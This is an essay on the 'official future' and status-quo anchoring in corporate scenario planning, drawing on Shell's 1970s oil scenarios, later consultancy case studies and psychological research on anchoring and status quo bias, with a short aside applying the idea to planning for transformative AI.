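# The "official future" and status-quo anchoring in corporate scenario planning

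## Background: forecasts, scenarios and transformative AI

In corporate planning, an official future is the future that an organisation's decision makers openly or tacitly expect and base their plans on. It usually resembles the present. The best-known attempt to dislodge one took place at the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell between 1971 and 1973, when a small team in London wrote scenarios (coherent stories of how the world outside the company could develop) to unsettle managers who expected the oil business to keep growing as it always had. Pierre Wack, an economist who had run planning at the subsidiary Shell Française, led the team. He worked with Ted Newland, a former Royal Air Force pilot who, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), had overseen Shell's operations in Nigeria.

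Some people who write safety plans for artificial intelligence (AI) assume that extremely powerful AI will arrive in a world much like today's, which raises a similar problem. The oil case is older and better documented, and most of the vocabulary comes from it.

### How an oil company planned in the 1960s

An oil company had to commit to new facilities many years ahead. *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, gives five years as the typical time to bring a new facility into service and fifteen as the time to amortise it (recover its cost). On those figures, a refinery approved in 1965 would open in 1970 and pay for itself by about 1985, so the directors who approved it were relying on demand from motorists and factories in the early 1980s.

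Before 1973 oil had the steadiest growth of any major industry, and demand for it rose faster than national income. If a company built a refinery too soon, a year or two of normal growth filled it. Planning in the first decade after the war was therefore mostly a matter of scheduling how many wells, tankers and depots to build, and in what order. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) describes the oil companies of the period as logistical machines whose managers took demand to be predictable and saw no need to attend to events outside the industry. This is an insiders' view, since Wilkinson had worked on Shell's scenario team and Kupers had been an executive there, but with growth so steady, managers had little reason to behave otherwise.

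Supply was the weaker side. The companies pumped oil in the Middle East and elsewhere under concessions, which were contracts with the governments of producer countries. Many dated from the early twentieth century and, as Andersson (2021) explains in *Ghost in a Shell*, reflected the idea that oil was worth almost nothing until it was extracted. Concessions began to expire in the 1950s and 1960s, and several governments nationalised their oil. In 1960 a group of producer countries founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Its members wanted to limit output jointly, a practice that Turnbull traces to the United States, where regulators had restricted domestic production since the 1930s.

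The new balance of power showed in Teheran on 14 February 1971, when the companies signed a price agreement with OPEC's six Persian Gulf members. They had negotiated over the posted price, which governments used to calculate taxes whatever the oil actually sold for. Time's *Oil Power to the Producers* (1971) reported that the posted price would rise by 35 cents a barrel at once, with further increases each year until 1975, and that the tax rate would rise to 55 per cent. This immediately gave the Gulf governments almost 30 per cent more revenue. In exchange, they promised to ask for nothing beyond the agreed increases for five years. *OPEC Oil* (1971), a US State Department intelligence note written four days after the signing, records that some oilmen already doubted the deal would last that long. Even if it did, the two sides would have to negotiate again in 1975, and Shell's planners came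 to use that year as their best guess for when trouble would start.

### The Unified Planning Machinery and the studies that cast doubt on it

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, or UPM. It covered the whole business, from oil in the ground to tankers, refineries and petrol stations, and planned six years ahead, with the first year in detail and the other five in broader lines. Wilkinson and Kupers describe it as a computer-driven system, of a kind then fashionable, meant to bring discipline to cash-flow planning. Historians disagree about how it worked. Andersson describes a computerised model that produced five-year forecasts, while Turnbull describes staff using calculators and paper ledgers. The six-year figure comes from Wack, who worked at Shell while the system was in use, so it is probably right. Either way, the forecasts extrapolated from the past. Wack concluded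 that managers had unintentionally designed UPM for a predictable world of "more of the same".

Six years was also too short. A refinery approved at the start of the plan would open near the end of it, so the forecast stopped at about the point where the investment began to earn money. Shell's management soon saw this problem and commissioned some longer-range studies.

Newland was assigned one of these. In 1965 Jimmy Davidson, then head of economics and planning for exploration and production, put him in charge of Long-Term Studies. At first this consisted of Newland in a cubicle on the eighteenth floor, and he later recalled having no real indication of what anyone wanted from him. He produced a study of the year 2000, in which, by Turnbull's account, he calculated that the world would by then need 110 million more barrels of oil a day. He thought the industry was unlikely to be able to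 supply them without provoking geopolitical tensions. He added that producer countries were growing more assertive and might nationalise their oil, and he encouraged Shell to move into coal and nuclear power.

In 1985, Wack described the message of Shell's year-2000 work more strongly than a document from the time does. He wrote that expansion "simply could not continue", that the market would swing from favouring buyers to favouring sellers, that the price of oil would jump, and that the big companies risked becoming as heavy and inflexible as dinosaurs. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, a dissertation based on archival research, quotes a Shell planning study of December 1967, which forecast a downturn in the growth of the oil business "at or soon after the end of the century". That was more than thirty years away, too distant to worry most managers. Wack may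 have had a different study in mind, since Shell carried out several. But he was writing twelve years after the oil crisis, and hindsight probably sharpened his summary.

Shell then asked a dozen of its largest operating companies and business sectors to look fifteen years ahead, in an exercise called Horizon Year Planning. Wack's team in Paris faced two large unknowns: how much natural gas would be available to compete with oil, and whether France would liberalise an oil regime that favoured national companies. Two possibilities for each gave four scenarios. The team soon found that working out each one in the detail UPM required would nearly quadruple the labour. Worse, the scenarios pointed to simple and conflicting strategies, so they did not help managers decide. Wack later classed them as "first-generation" scenarios, useful for little beyond learning what to ask next.

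The findings across the company were more telling because each led to the next. If demand kept growing as everyone expected, there would soon be almost no spare capacity to produce crude oil. The Persian Gulf would have to make up the shortfall, and its output would climb so steeply that its reserves, measured in years of production left, would shrink fast. But oil was the only valuable thing several Gulf states owned, so they had good reason to make it last. They would hold production back, and by doing so they might dominate the world energy market for ten or fifteen years. The planners thought only something close to a lasting worldwide depression could cut demand enough to prevent this.

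That argument starts from Shell's own forecast. Reaching its conclusion required only extending the steady growth in demand from six years to fifteen and asking who would supply the oil, and why they would want to. UPM had no place for the question of suppliers' motives. In 1971 Shell began to try scenarios alongside UPM, and after 1973 Shell phased UPM out.

The doubts were slow to affect price forecasts. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, cites a Shell paper of January 1971 whose writers apparently could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985 (Jefferson 2022, in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*). In its anniversary history of the scenarios, Shell (2013) says the price rose from around $2.50 to $11 within weeks in the crisis that began in October 1973.

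### Herman Kahn's scenarios

Shell's planners took the idea of the scenario from Herman Kahn, an American strategist who worked on nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force. In the late 1940s Kahn began to tell short stories about how hostile states might use nuclear weapons. The journalist Art Kleiner, in strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, credits the name to Leo Rosten, one of the film people Kahn knew in California. The word has its theatrical meaning, an outline of a plot. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, stresses that Kahn treated scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events for use in planning, and therefore attached no probabilities to them.

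Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute, which sold his methods to companies as well as governments. His book *The Year 2000*, written with Anthony Wiener and published in 1967, made long-range thinking respectable in business. According to Fosbrook, Kahn and Wiener listed thirteen trends that had run for decades, built a "Standard World" from them, and set a number of "canonical variations" beside it. The standard world was "surprise-free" and optimistic, with more growth, more technology and higher living standards everywhere. Large corporations paid well to hear about it. Newland and Wack both attended Hudson seminars, and Shell's interest grew when its executives learned that their rival Exxon was working with Kahn and Wiener's conclusions.

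Kahn taught Shell to imagine other futures, but he had made his name in business with a "surprise-free" one, in which existing trends continued. He generally opposed simple extrapolation, arguing that the interesting "what if" questions involve several things changing abruptly at once, but many of his corporate clients adopted the surprise-free world from his work. Shell's planners kept the term for the scenario in which managers' existing expectations come true, and they included it so that managers would find their own view among the scenarios.

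Wilkinson and Kupers distinguish an American approach to scenarios, which came to assign likelihoods to outcomes, from a French one, associated with Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, which focused on what ought to happen. If Millett is right, this description of the American approach fits Kahn's successors better than Kahn himself. Newland and Wack knew both traditions but required only that a scenario be plausible. They also had to supply the substance of their scenarios themselves because, as Jefferson remarks, the Hudson Institute had little to offer on energy.

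### How a scenario differs from a forecast

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, perhaps with a margin of error. Wack wrote that forecasts are right more often than not, "and that is what makes them so dangerous". Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today, and since most tomorrows are, managers learn to rely on forecasts. The forecasts fail when the world shifts, which is when a company most needs warning and has the most money committed to the old pattern.

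Wack took his evidence from short-term forecasts of the American economy, the best-staffed forecasting of the day. Stephen McNees of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had followed the leading forecasters since 1970 and found them quite successful for more than half of the period. They made large errors on four occasions, and each time they had missed or misread a turn: the recession that began in 1973, the inflation of 1978 and 1979, the recovery of 1980, and the slump of 1982. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was for growth of 2.1 per cent in the following year, but output fell by 1.8 per cent. Four episodes are not many, and Wack chose them to make a case, but the pattern is what one would expect of any method that relies on continuity. A good record in calm years is therefore little evidence of how the same method will perform in turbulent ones.

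Forecasters can admit more uncertainty by publishing a range, but the range can still be anchored to the present. Shell's *A Probabilistic Approach*, from January 1971, gave a range with a ceiling of $2.75 and even included a section on writing scenarios, but it set that range around the price at the time. Wack made the same objection to scenarios that merely attach two numbers to an obvious unknown, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, because a manager can read both figures and go on thinking about the oil market exactly as before.

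The definition of a scenario is fairly settled. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, searched the scenario-planning literature for sentences stating what a scenario is, and found more agreement than the field's reputation for confusion would suggest. A scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future and the outside forces at work in it. It belongs to a set, prepared so that each scenario is a meaningful alternative to the others. The set matters because a single story about the future, however vivid, is easily mistaken for a prediction.

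The refinery planner can also use a forecast to estimate how much capacity the company will need in 1975, and a set of scenarios to ask whether the refinery would still be profitable if the Gulf states cut production, and what the company would wish it had done. Scenarios are much harder to judge by waiting to see what happens. Events can show that a forecast was wrong, but a planner whose scenario does not come about can always answer that it was never a prediction.

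### Transformative AI and takeoff

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by automating most research. The definition is based on effects rather than ability, so a system could outperform every human expert in some field and still not qualify if economies, governments and laboratories went on much as before. Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to transformative AI. It is fast if it takes months and slow if it takes many years. A slow takeoff would give people time to watch what was happening, change their laws and correct their mistakes, while in a fast one they would have to rely largely on the institutions and safeguards they had at the start.

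People write AI safety plans in advance because a fast takeoff would leave little time to start the research, security work or legislation it called for, and because some mistakes with AI that powerful might be impossible to undo. Like the directors who approved a refinery in 1965, these planners have to assume something about the world in which their decisions will take effect. Those who practise nearcasting assume that transformative AI will arrive in a world otherwise similar to today's.

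## What an official future is

In *Plotting Your Scenarios*, James Ogilvy and Peter Schwartz (1998) define an official future as the one that decision makers openly or tacitly expect. Both men helped found the Global Business Network, a Californian consultancy that taught scenario planning to companies and governments, and Schwartz had earlier worked on scenarios at Shell.

The definition refers to decision makers because they commit the money. Newland doubted that Shell's growth could last, but he did not decide whether to build refineries. The directors did, so Shell's official future was what they expected. They had stated some of it in the company's six-year plans, but not the belief that proved wrong, which was that producer countries would keep wanting to sell as much oil as the companies wanted to pump.

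An expectation is also only worth calling an official future if a plan depends on it. An oil director may be quite sure that people will one day live on Mars, but if no budget depends on that belief, it is just an opinion. By contrast, Shell's refineries and tankers depended on its belief about the producers for fifteen years at a time.

### Where the phrase comes from

Wack described the official future in 1985 without using the term. He wrote of an "implicit worldview" at Shell, which he summed up as "explore and drill, build refineries, order tankers, and expand markets". He also argued that every manager makes decisions inside a mental model of the world, which he called the manager's microcosm, and that a company has a shared one. During a sabbatical in Japan, he noticed that managers at Nippon Steel saw the steel market differently from their counterparts at Usinor, the French steelmaker.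 The companies had different priorities and behaved differently, and Wack thought each was acting rationally given its managers' view of the market.

A microcosm, the managers' picture of their business, is broader than an official future. It also includes their beliefs about how the steel market works today, who the competitors are and what customers care about. The official future is what managers expect to happen next, which they mostly derive from the rest of the picture. Wack concluded that managers would not change their behaviour until the wider picture changed, so a new forecast on its own would achieve little.

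The phrase was in print by the spring of 1992. Art Kleiner's "The End of the Official Future", in the March/April 1992 issue of the magazine *Garbage*, is about why the utility Pacific Gas and Electric was no longer building nuclear power plants. The article is listed in *Scenario Planning*, the bibliography in a later edition of Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View*. Scenario planners were probably already using the phrase, since a magazine headline is an unlikely place to coin a technical term.

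Schwartz may have been one of them. His book first appeared in 1991. O'Keefe (2000) reviewed the 1996 edition in *Planning for Multiple Futures* and says Schwartz complained that organisations too often plan to "their Official Future". But that edition came out after Kleiner's article, so the review doesn't show who used the phrase first.

O'Keefe describes the official future as the most likely scenario, or the one the organisation most desires. Desire is a poor test, because a board can base its plans on a future it dreads rather than the one it wants. But wishful thinking sometimes leads people to expect the future they want, which may be why the two ideas so often appear together.

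Writers now also apply the phrase to the period before it was coined. Paltschik (2023) lists official futures with "illusionary thinking" and "dominant ideas of progress" as habits that gave way once companies took up scenarios. This is a fair description of what Wack was fighting, but it is too optimistic as history, because consultants were still finding official futures in large companies in 2024 and 2025.

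### What the future contains and how people hold it

People who use the phrase usually mean that the official future looks like the present. They usually also mean that nobody has examined it and that the organisation has no alternative to it. The two often go together, but either can be true without the other.

An official future that "looks like the present" can still include growth. Shell's managers expected the oil business to be much bigger in 1980 than in 1965, but they assumed that the trend and the rules that had kept it going would stay the same. Lang and Ramírez (2024) similarly say in *How Ghost Scenarios Haunt Strategy Execution* that such pictures rest on a few implicit trends, which leaders project forward without asking whether they might change.

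The trend that an official future extends can be one of rapid change. Lang and Ramírez, who teach scenario planning at Oxford, worked with Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions. In 2021 the number of cryptocurrencies more than doubled, to over 9,000. Extending that growth would have led to a payments system quite unlike the existing one, but it would still have been extrapolation. Swift's executives looked instead at what might interrupt the growth, including scenarios in which people stopped trusting the technology or private financial institutions altogether.

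People have examined an expectation if they have put it into words, asked what could make it false, and compared their plan against at least one other way things could go. They may still keep the expectation afterwards. The insurer AXA, another of Lang and Ramírez's cases, wanted to remain a leader on climate and had assumed that the environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards of the day would continue to define leadership. Participants in an exercise at Oxford imagined technology platforms taking over the insurers and imposing their own ESG priorities, governments setting strict rules, and climate damage so severe that businesses dropped the social and governance parts of ESG. AXA kept its goal but began to prepare other strategies in case good performance by current standards stopped mattering.

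Shell is an even clearer example, because the planners' expectations stayed almost the same while their status changed. The first of the four scenarios they wrote in 1971 was surprise-free, and Wack says they took it almost entirely from the old planning system. The planners now presented those expectations to managers as one of four possibilities instead of as the plan. But including an assumption in a set of scenarios does not guarantee that anyone has examined it. All four scenarios assumed that producer governments would raise their share of oil revenue when the Teheran agreement was renegotiated in 1975, but the crisis came two years earlier.

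The distinction between an official future's content and its status matters because the remedies differ. Managers could correct a fault in content by expecting more change. If the fault is in its status, they have to look at alternatives, though they may reasonably return to the future they started with. The distinction also affects what a critic has to prove. Reading a plan is enough to show that it assumes a world much like today's, but showing that the planners never considered anything else takes evidence about the planners.

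### Forecasts, visions, planning assumptions and ghost scenarios

A forecast has an author and a date, and it exists whether or not anyone acts on it. It can become an official future if the directors adopt it and stop asking where it came from. Shell's year-2000 studies forecast trouble, but the directors did not plan by them, so those forecasts were never Shell's official future. Wack reproduces a 1978 forecast of oil demand by a major oil company that spent more than most on studying its business environment. The forecast gave a range rather than a single figure, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside that range.

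A company's public vision is different again, and people disagree about what "official future" means. *Official future*, an undated note on a futures-studies website, cites an essay by the historian Nils Gilman, "The Official Future Is Dead! Long Live the Official Future!", for the view that every human group, from a family to a country, shares "usually unstated" assumptions about what is going to happen. The note proposes calling those assumptions "future imaginaries" and keeping "official future" for something an organisation has stated. Its example is a carmaker that publishes a timeline and a glossy video about self-driving cars. The managers may not believe the timeline, but they are willing to publish it because it pleases shareholders and customers, or because it may shift public expectations in the company's favour.

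Scenario planners coined the phrase "official future" for beliefs that steer decisions, so a video that nobody in the company believes does not qualify, although the note's author is right that "official" suggests an announcement in ordinary English. Under Ogilvy and Schwartz's definition, an official future can be stated or unstated, provided the decision makers believe it. The carmaker's spending would show what its decision makers believe. If it is closing engine plants on the schedule in the video, the public vision is also its official future, but if it is quietly building new ones, its official future is something else. The note's author worries most about companies that lose track of the difference, which could easily happen to a company that repeats its own publicity for long enough.

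Planners also make assumptions that they do not believe, or have no opinion about, because they need a number to start work. A finance department may tell every division to budget for oil at $70 a barrel so that the budgets can be compared. Everyone knows that someone chose the figure and that it may be wrong. A stipulated planning assumption like this is harmless as long as people remember that they stipulated it. But once other plans have been built around the $70 and the people who chose it have moved on, it can become an official future without anyone having decided to believe it. A useful check is whether anyone has worked out what the company would do at $40 or $120.

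The concept closest to the official future is the ghost scenario, Lang and Ramírez's name for the unexamined assumptions about the future within a strategy. They chose the word "ghost" because the assumptions are invisible and may return to haunt the company. They compare executives to people looking at the Rubin vase, a drawing that can be seen as a vase or as two faces in profile, but never as both at once. In the same way, executives focus on the strategy, and the world in which it has to work becomes background. The analogy isn't evidence of how executives think, but it explains why Lang and Ramírez recommend setting aside time to look at the background alone.

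Lang and Ramírez's main example is the British railway. In July 2022 the air temperature in Britain passed 40°C for the first time on record, and some rails heated to just over 62°C and bent. Operators cancelled many trains and slowed others to 60 miles an hour. Lang and Ramírez say the engineers had designed the track for air temperatures no higher than 27°C. They probably misunderstood the figure, since British summers regularly exceed 27°C. It matches the rail temperature at which British engineers set the steel to be free of stress, and track set this way tolerates much hotter days. Lang and Ramírez are still right that the engineers had based their standard on the climate of the past.

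The railway also shows how a ghost scenario can differ from an official future. An official future is what people believe will happen, while a ghost scenario is what would have to happen for a strategy to work. Most railway managers in 2022 would presumably have said that the climate was warming, but the track still reflected an older assumption about the climate. When the two differ like this, interviews with executives will be reassuring, and the older assumption will show up only in the assets and contracts. In most companies the official future and the ghost scenario overlap heavily, because the people who hold the beliefs also wrote the strategy.

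### Hard cases

Ogilvy and Schwartz describe a utility whose managers believed in an official future of deep recession, though it was not the future the company most wanted. An official future therefore need not be a pleasant continuation of the present. A utility that builds for a recession without testing that assumption against alternatives can end up with too few power stations, just as one that builds for endless growth can end up with too many.

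An official future can predict a break with the present. The utility's managers may have been extrapolating from a slump, if business was already bad, but that explanation does not fit the American health companies that Ogilvy and Schwartz also discuss. Those companies planned for the sweeping health insurance reform that President Clinton proposed in 1993, which failed in Congress the following year. A company that had reorganised itself around the proposed law had an official future in which the rules of its industry changed completely. A manager who assumed that nothing would happen would have predicted federal law more accurately.

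An official future can be wrong because it includes too much change, which is a reason to be cautious about using a dramatic story to make a company less complacent. If the directors stop believing in steady growth and all start believing in the same upheaval, they have replaced one official future with another. They may be worse off, because upheavals are less common than ordinary years.

The official future comes true for most companies in most years, just as most forecasts do. Shell's managers, for example, got the growth they expected until the 1970s. Their expectation was still an official future, because the term describes how people hold an expectation before the event, regardless of the outcome.

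Wack says that when a decision turns out well, people credit the manager with good judgment, when really the manager's mental map matched the fundamentals of the real world. The match may come from careful thought or from a run of calm years, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Each success also gives the manager another reason not to revise the map.

Whether a company should examine its official future depends more on how much it has committed to that future, and how long it would take to back out, than on how likely the future is to be wrong. The exercise takes up senior people's time, and a business that can reverse its decisions within a few months may do better to wait and react. A bakery chain that rents its shops by the year loses little by assuming that next year will resemble this one, but an oil company building a refinery can lose a great deal.

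### How to find an organisation's official future

Asking the chief executive to describe the official future is unlikely to be enough, because part of it is usually unstated. In the Global Business Network's procedure, the consultants hold 10 to 15 interviews before any scenario work begins and look for shared expectations. One executive's assumption may be a personal quirk, but if a dozen executives in different departments take it for granted, the company probably plans by it.

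A company can repeat the usual strategy exercises every year without questioning its official future because, as Lang and Ramírez explain, each exercise takes that future as its starting point. In a SWOT analysis, managers judge strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats against the competitors, customers and regulations they already know. In stakeholder mapping, they rank outside groups by their power and interest now or in one expected future. In a war game, they work out rivals' moves in the world as it is currently developing, which leaves out rivals from other industries.

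*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, describes how Fazer, a Finnish maker of confectionery, bread and plant-based drinks, and Unum Limited, the British arm of an American insurer, each recently tried to find its ghost scenario. One author is a director in Fazer's confectionery business and another works on strategy at Unum, so the paper is better evidence of what the companies did than of how much it helped them.

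Fazer first asked itself "what if" questions, such as what would happen if sales volume fell by more than a tenth or demand became much weaker. The strategy team found that these did not stretch anyone's thinking. People can answer a question about falling sales by working out how to absorb the fall, without considering what might cause it. The team then interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the managers all agreed people in the business held. Many concerned the supply of raw materials. The planners and the management team chose three or four to concentrate on, and in March 2024, 20 senior staff spent two days working through eight of the 15.

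Nobody at Fazer doubted that the climate was changing, but its managers had treated climate change mainly as a matter of cutting the company's own emissions. They had thought much less about how it would affect the company. The exercise revealed an assumption that the crops Fazer buys would go on growing where they grow now. The team wrote a scenario in which efforts to protect the harvests failed, and went on to project where the crops might grow in future.

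At Unum, which sells income protection and other employee benefits covering more than 2.8 million people in Britain, the team compiled a list of assumptions from strategy documents, board minutes, company announcements, a recent survey of the executives and interviews with them. Senior managers confirmed the list, and the strategy director chose two assumptions to test. One was about whether AI would mostly destroy jobs or create skilled ones, and the other was about how far the government would intervene, especially in the labour market. Both matter to Unum because its customers are employers and its products exist alongside state benefits.

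In February 2025 staff and a few outsiders met for a day. The organisers handed out cards with opposing claims, such as that AI would create highly skilled jobs and that it would displace workers on a large scale. Each group had to work out a believable chain of events leading to the outcomes on its cards by 2040, ten years after the end of the strategy they were preparing. The final set had three new scenarios and the ghost scenario, which the team wrote up as a full story like the others. Executives could then compare their own expectations with the alternatives on equal terms.

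In interviews, people report the beliefs they are aware of and may leave out assumptions that seem too obvious to mention. Documents can lack candour because people write them for an audience. Board minutes are probably the best of Unum's sources because they record what directors approved and sometimes why, while company announcements are more like the carmaker's video. Fazer's rule that all the managers had to agree an assumption was current in the business works well for finding a consensus, but it would miss a belief that only the finance department held, even if that department controlled the investment budget.

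Managers also decide which assumptions to test. In *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (2025), the published version of the article, Ramírez and colleagues set out a six-step process in which the team picks three to five assumptions and checks the choice with top management. They involve top management because executives use scenarios that address their own worries and shelve the rest. But this lets the people with the most invested in the official future protect the parts of it they least want to lose. An outsider with access to the accounts could guard against this by asking what would have to be true for each large investment to pay off.

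The method does at least show what an official future contains, and Unum's was much what Ogilvy and Schwartz would have predicted. The executives' business was insuring against misfortune, and they faced a weak economy, slower employment growth and a strained health service. Yet they mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption from AI.

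## Anchoring and status quo bias as causes of an official future

Unum's executives saw plenty of trouble around them but still mostly expected current trends to continue. Psychologists have studied two habits that might lead people to expect this. People tend to stay too close to their starting number when estimating an unknown quantity, and to favour the option they already have when making a choice. Most of the evidence comes from individuals answering questionnaires, so applying it to what an oil company's directors believe about the next fifteen years requires some argument.

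### Anchoring

People often estimate a quantity by adjusting an initial value. When they adjust too little, their estimates are biased towards that value, so different starting points lead to different answers. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) called this anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*.

In their best-known experiment on anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those whose number was 10 and 45 per cent among those whose number was 65, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

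Planners usually start from something they know or have partly worked out rather than a random number, and Tversky and Kahneman showed that this can be an anchor too. They gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The students had time for only the first few multiplications and had to guess the rest. Those first steps give a larger subtotal in the descending order, and the median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one. Both were far below the correct answer, 40,320. Someone who extrapolates compound growth by eye from its first few years could make the same mistake.

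Anchoring also makes people's ranges too narrow. In studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, people gave low and high figures for a quantity, chosen so that the true value should fall outside them only 2 per cent of the time. It fell outside about 30 per cent of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people starting from their best estimate and not moving far enough from it in either direction. This may be why Shell's planners set such a low ceiling on the oil price in January 1971.

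The wording of a question affects how overconfident people's estimates are. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to name figures that the true value had a one in ten chance of falling beyond. It fell beyond them 24 per cent of the time, so the group was much too confident. They showed those figures to a second group and asked for the odds that the true value fell beyond them. The second group put the chance at 34 per cent on average, against an actual 26 per cent, so they were slightly too cautious. A planner might therefore learn more by asking colleagues how likely oil is to pass $5 than by asking for the highest price they can imagine.

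### Why people adjust too little

On one account of anchoring, people move away from a starting value in steps and stop too soon. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, studied anchors that people supply for themselves. For example, someone estimating the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, where water freezes, knowing that the answer must be lower. Epley and Gilovich found that people tend to stop adjusting once they reach a plausible value, which leaves them at the near edge of the plausible range. A person who thinks vodka might freeze anywhere between −10°C and −40°C, and who works down from zero, will say something close to −10°C.

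The other account, selective accessibility, attributes anchoring to memory. A person who considers whether the answer might be 65 per cent recalls facts that fit that figure, then bases an estimate on this biased sample. If insufficient adjustment was the cause, a planner who started from oil at $2.50 would have stopped too soon, at the smallest price rise that seemed believable. Under selective accessibility, the planner would have thought mainly of the reasons why oil was cheap.

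Epley and Gilovich argued in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) that people adjust from anchors they generate themselves but not from uncertain ones that somebody else provides. Simmons and colleagues (2010) found that people also adjust from provided anchors, but that this is hard to detect because people are often unsure which direction to adjust in. Simmons and colleagues concluded that the two accounts are complementary.

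More recent work has made the cause of anchoring less certain. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if people adjust step by step, hurrying them should leave them closer to the anchor. In four preregistered studies with 898 participants, hurrying made no measurable difference. In one study, people under time pressure answered in about four seconds and the others in about ten, but the anchors affected both groups about equally. Röseler and colleagues want to drop the present version of the adjustment account, and they think earlier experiments refuted selective accessibility. A conference paper, *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, defends both explanations.

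Whatever its cause, anchoring is easy to reproduce. Röseler and colleagues asked 180 people to estimate the lengths of rivers, with a hint that the true length was above or below some figure. The figure was about half the true length for some rivers and twice the true length for others. Estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres longer with the high figures than with the low ones. But when the researchers had people answer on a visual scale or choose between two answers instead of typing a number, the effect mostly disappeared. One of those studies had only 60 participants, so the evidence is limited, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying anchoring to beliefs that nobody expresses as a number.

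Warning people may not help either. FORRT's replication catalogue, in its entry on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, lists a failed attempt to confirm that a warning affects how far people adjust from their own anchors. If that holds for managers, a talk on cognitive bias before the planning meeting will achieve little.

### Status quo bias

Unlike anchoring, which affects estimates, status quo bias affects choices: it is a preference for the existing state, or the default option, beyond what its merits justify. People have many good reasons to leave things alone, so to detect the bias, experimenters have to offer the same options with and without the label "current".

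In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave decision questions to 486 students at Boston University and Harvard, most of them in the first year of a business degree. In one question, the students divided a national safety budget between car safety and highway safety. Some students saw four possible splits, with none identified as the current budget. Others read that one of the four was the current budget and chose whether to keep or change it. The table gives the percentage of students who chose each split.

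| Cars–highways split | As the present budget | On equal terms | As a change from the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 52 | 18 | 16 |
| 30–70 | 54 | 39 | 28 |
| 60–40 | 37 | 21 | 6 |
| 50–50 | 32 | 21 | 24 |

Each split was most popular when it was described as the current budget. With that label, the 70–30 split went from the least popular of the four to the choice of half the students. Across all such questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that the share choosing an option as the status quo was about 0.17 plus 0.83 times the share choosing it when no option was labelled the status quo. The label therefore matters most for options with little support. An option that 10 per cent would otherwise choose rises to about 25 per cent, while one that 80 per cent would choose rises only to about 83 per cent.

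Another of their questions shows both effects. Students acting as water commissioner divided a limited supply between a town and its farmers during a drought. They knew how much water each side needed and how much the previous commissioner had given the town. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet when the previous allocation was 100,000, and 200,000 when it was 300,000. The old allocation clearly influenced them, but a difference of 200,000 acre-feet in it changed their average answer by only about a quarter of that amount.

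The closest thing to corporate planning in the questionnaire was a decision about an airline's fleet. Students leased aircraft for two consecutive years, one forecast to be good and the other bad, and could change the lease between years at no cost. Of the 23 students who planned for the bad year first, 43 per cent leased the larger fleet for it. Of the 28 who had already planned for the good year, 57 per cent leased the larger fleet for the bad one. The groups were small, so this is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if people tend to keep a fleet they chose for earlier conditions.

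In *Revisiting the status quo bias* (2021), Xiao, Piara and colleagues repeated four of the questions online, with 311 participants in one round and 316 in another. They found the bias in the choice of safety budget, investments and college jobs, but little sign of it in the choice of a car's colour. They also calculated that the original study had been too small, with an average 57 per cent chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

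The failure with the car may help explain what the other questions measured. Changing the colour of a car on order costs nothing and carries no risk. Xiao and colleagues point out that in the other cases participants could imagine drawbacks that the question did not rule out, such as moving house for a new job. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had similarly conceded that a student who knew nothing about road safety might assume that whoever set the present split of the safety budget had a good reason. Some of what looks like bias in these experiments is therefore probably sensible caution.

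### From single judgments to a shared belief

Anchoring best explains the numbers in an official future. Early in 1971 the *Harvard Business Review* published a panel of businessmen's forecasts for the 1970s, which Wack later reprinted. The panel expected industrial production to grow by 55 per cent over the decade, compared with 60 per cent in the 1960s. It expected unemployment to average about 5.5 per cent, the rate at the time, and inflation to be no higher than the existing rate of nearly 4.5 per cent a year. Recessions would be mild, probably no worse than that of 1960–61. Each answer is a recent figure, unchanged or slightly adjusted. A severe recession began in 1973, and inflation accelerated at the end of the decade.

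The panel's figures alone cannot show whether its members adjusted too little or adjusted sensibly and were unlucky. The figures look like a textbook case of anchoring, but a careful forecaster with no special knowledge of the 1970s might have written much the same. Unlike the wheel in the laboratory, which the experimenter knows is irrelevant, present inflation is relevant to future inflation, and nobody could say in 1971 exactly how far from it a forecaster should have moved.

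Anchoring explains Shell's mistaken belief about the producer countries less well. Nobody had started from a number and adjusted it too little, because nobody had asked how much oil the producers would want to sell. The belief was also not a choice between options, as in a test of status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser remark that in ordinary life people may not even notice that there is a decision to make. That remark describes an official future better than any of their experimental results, but their experiments could not test it because every question spelled out the alternatives.

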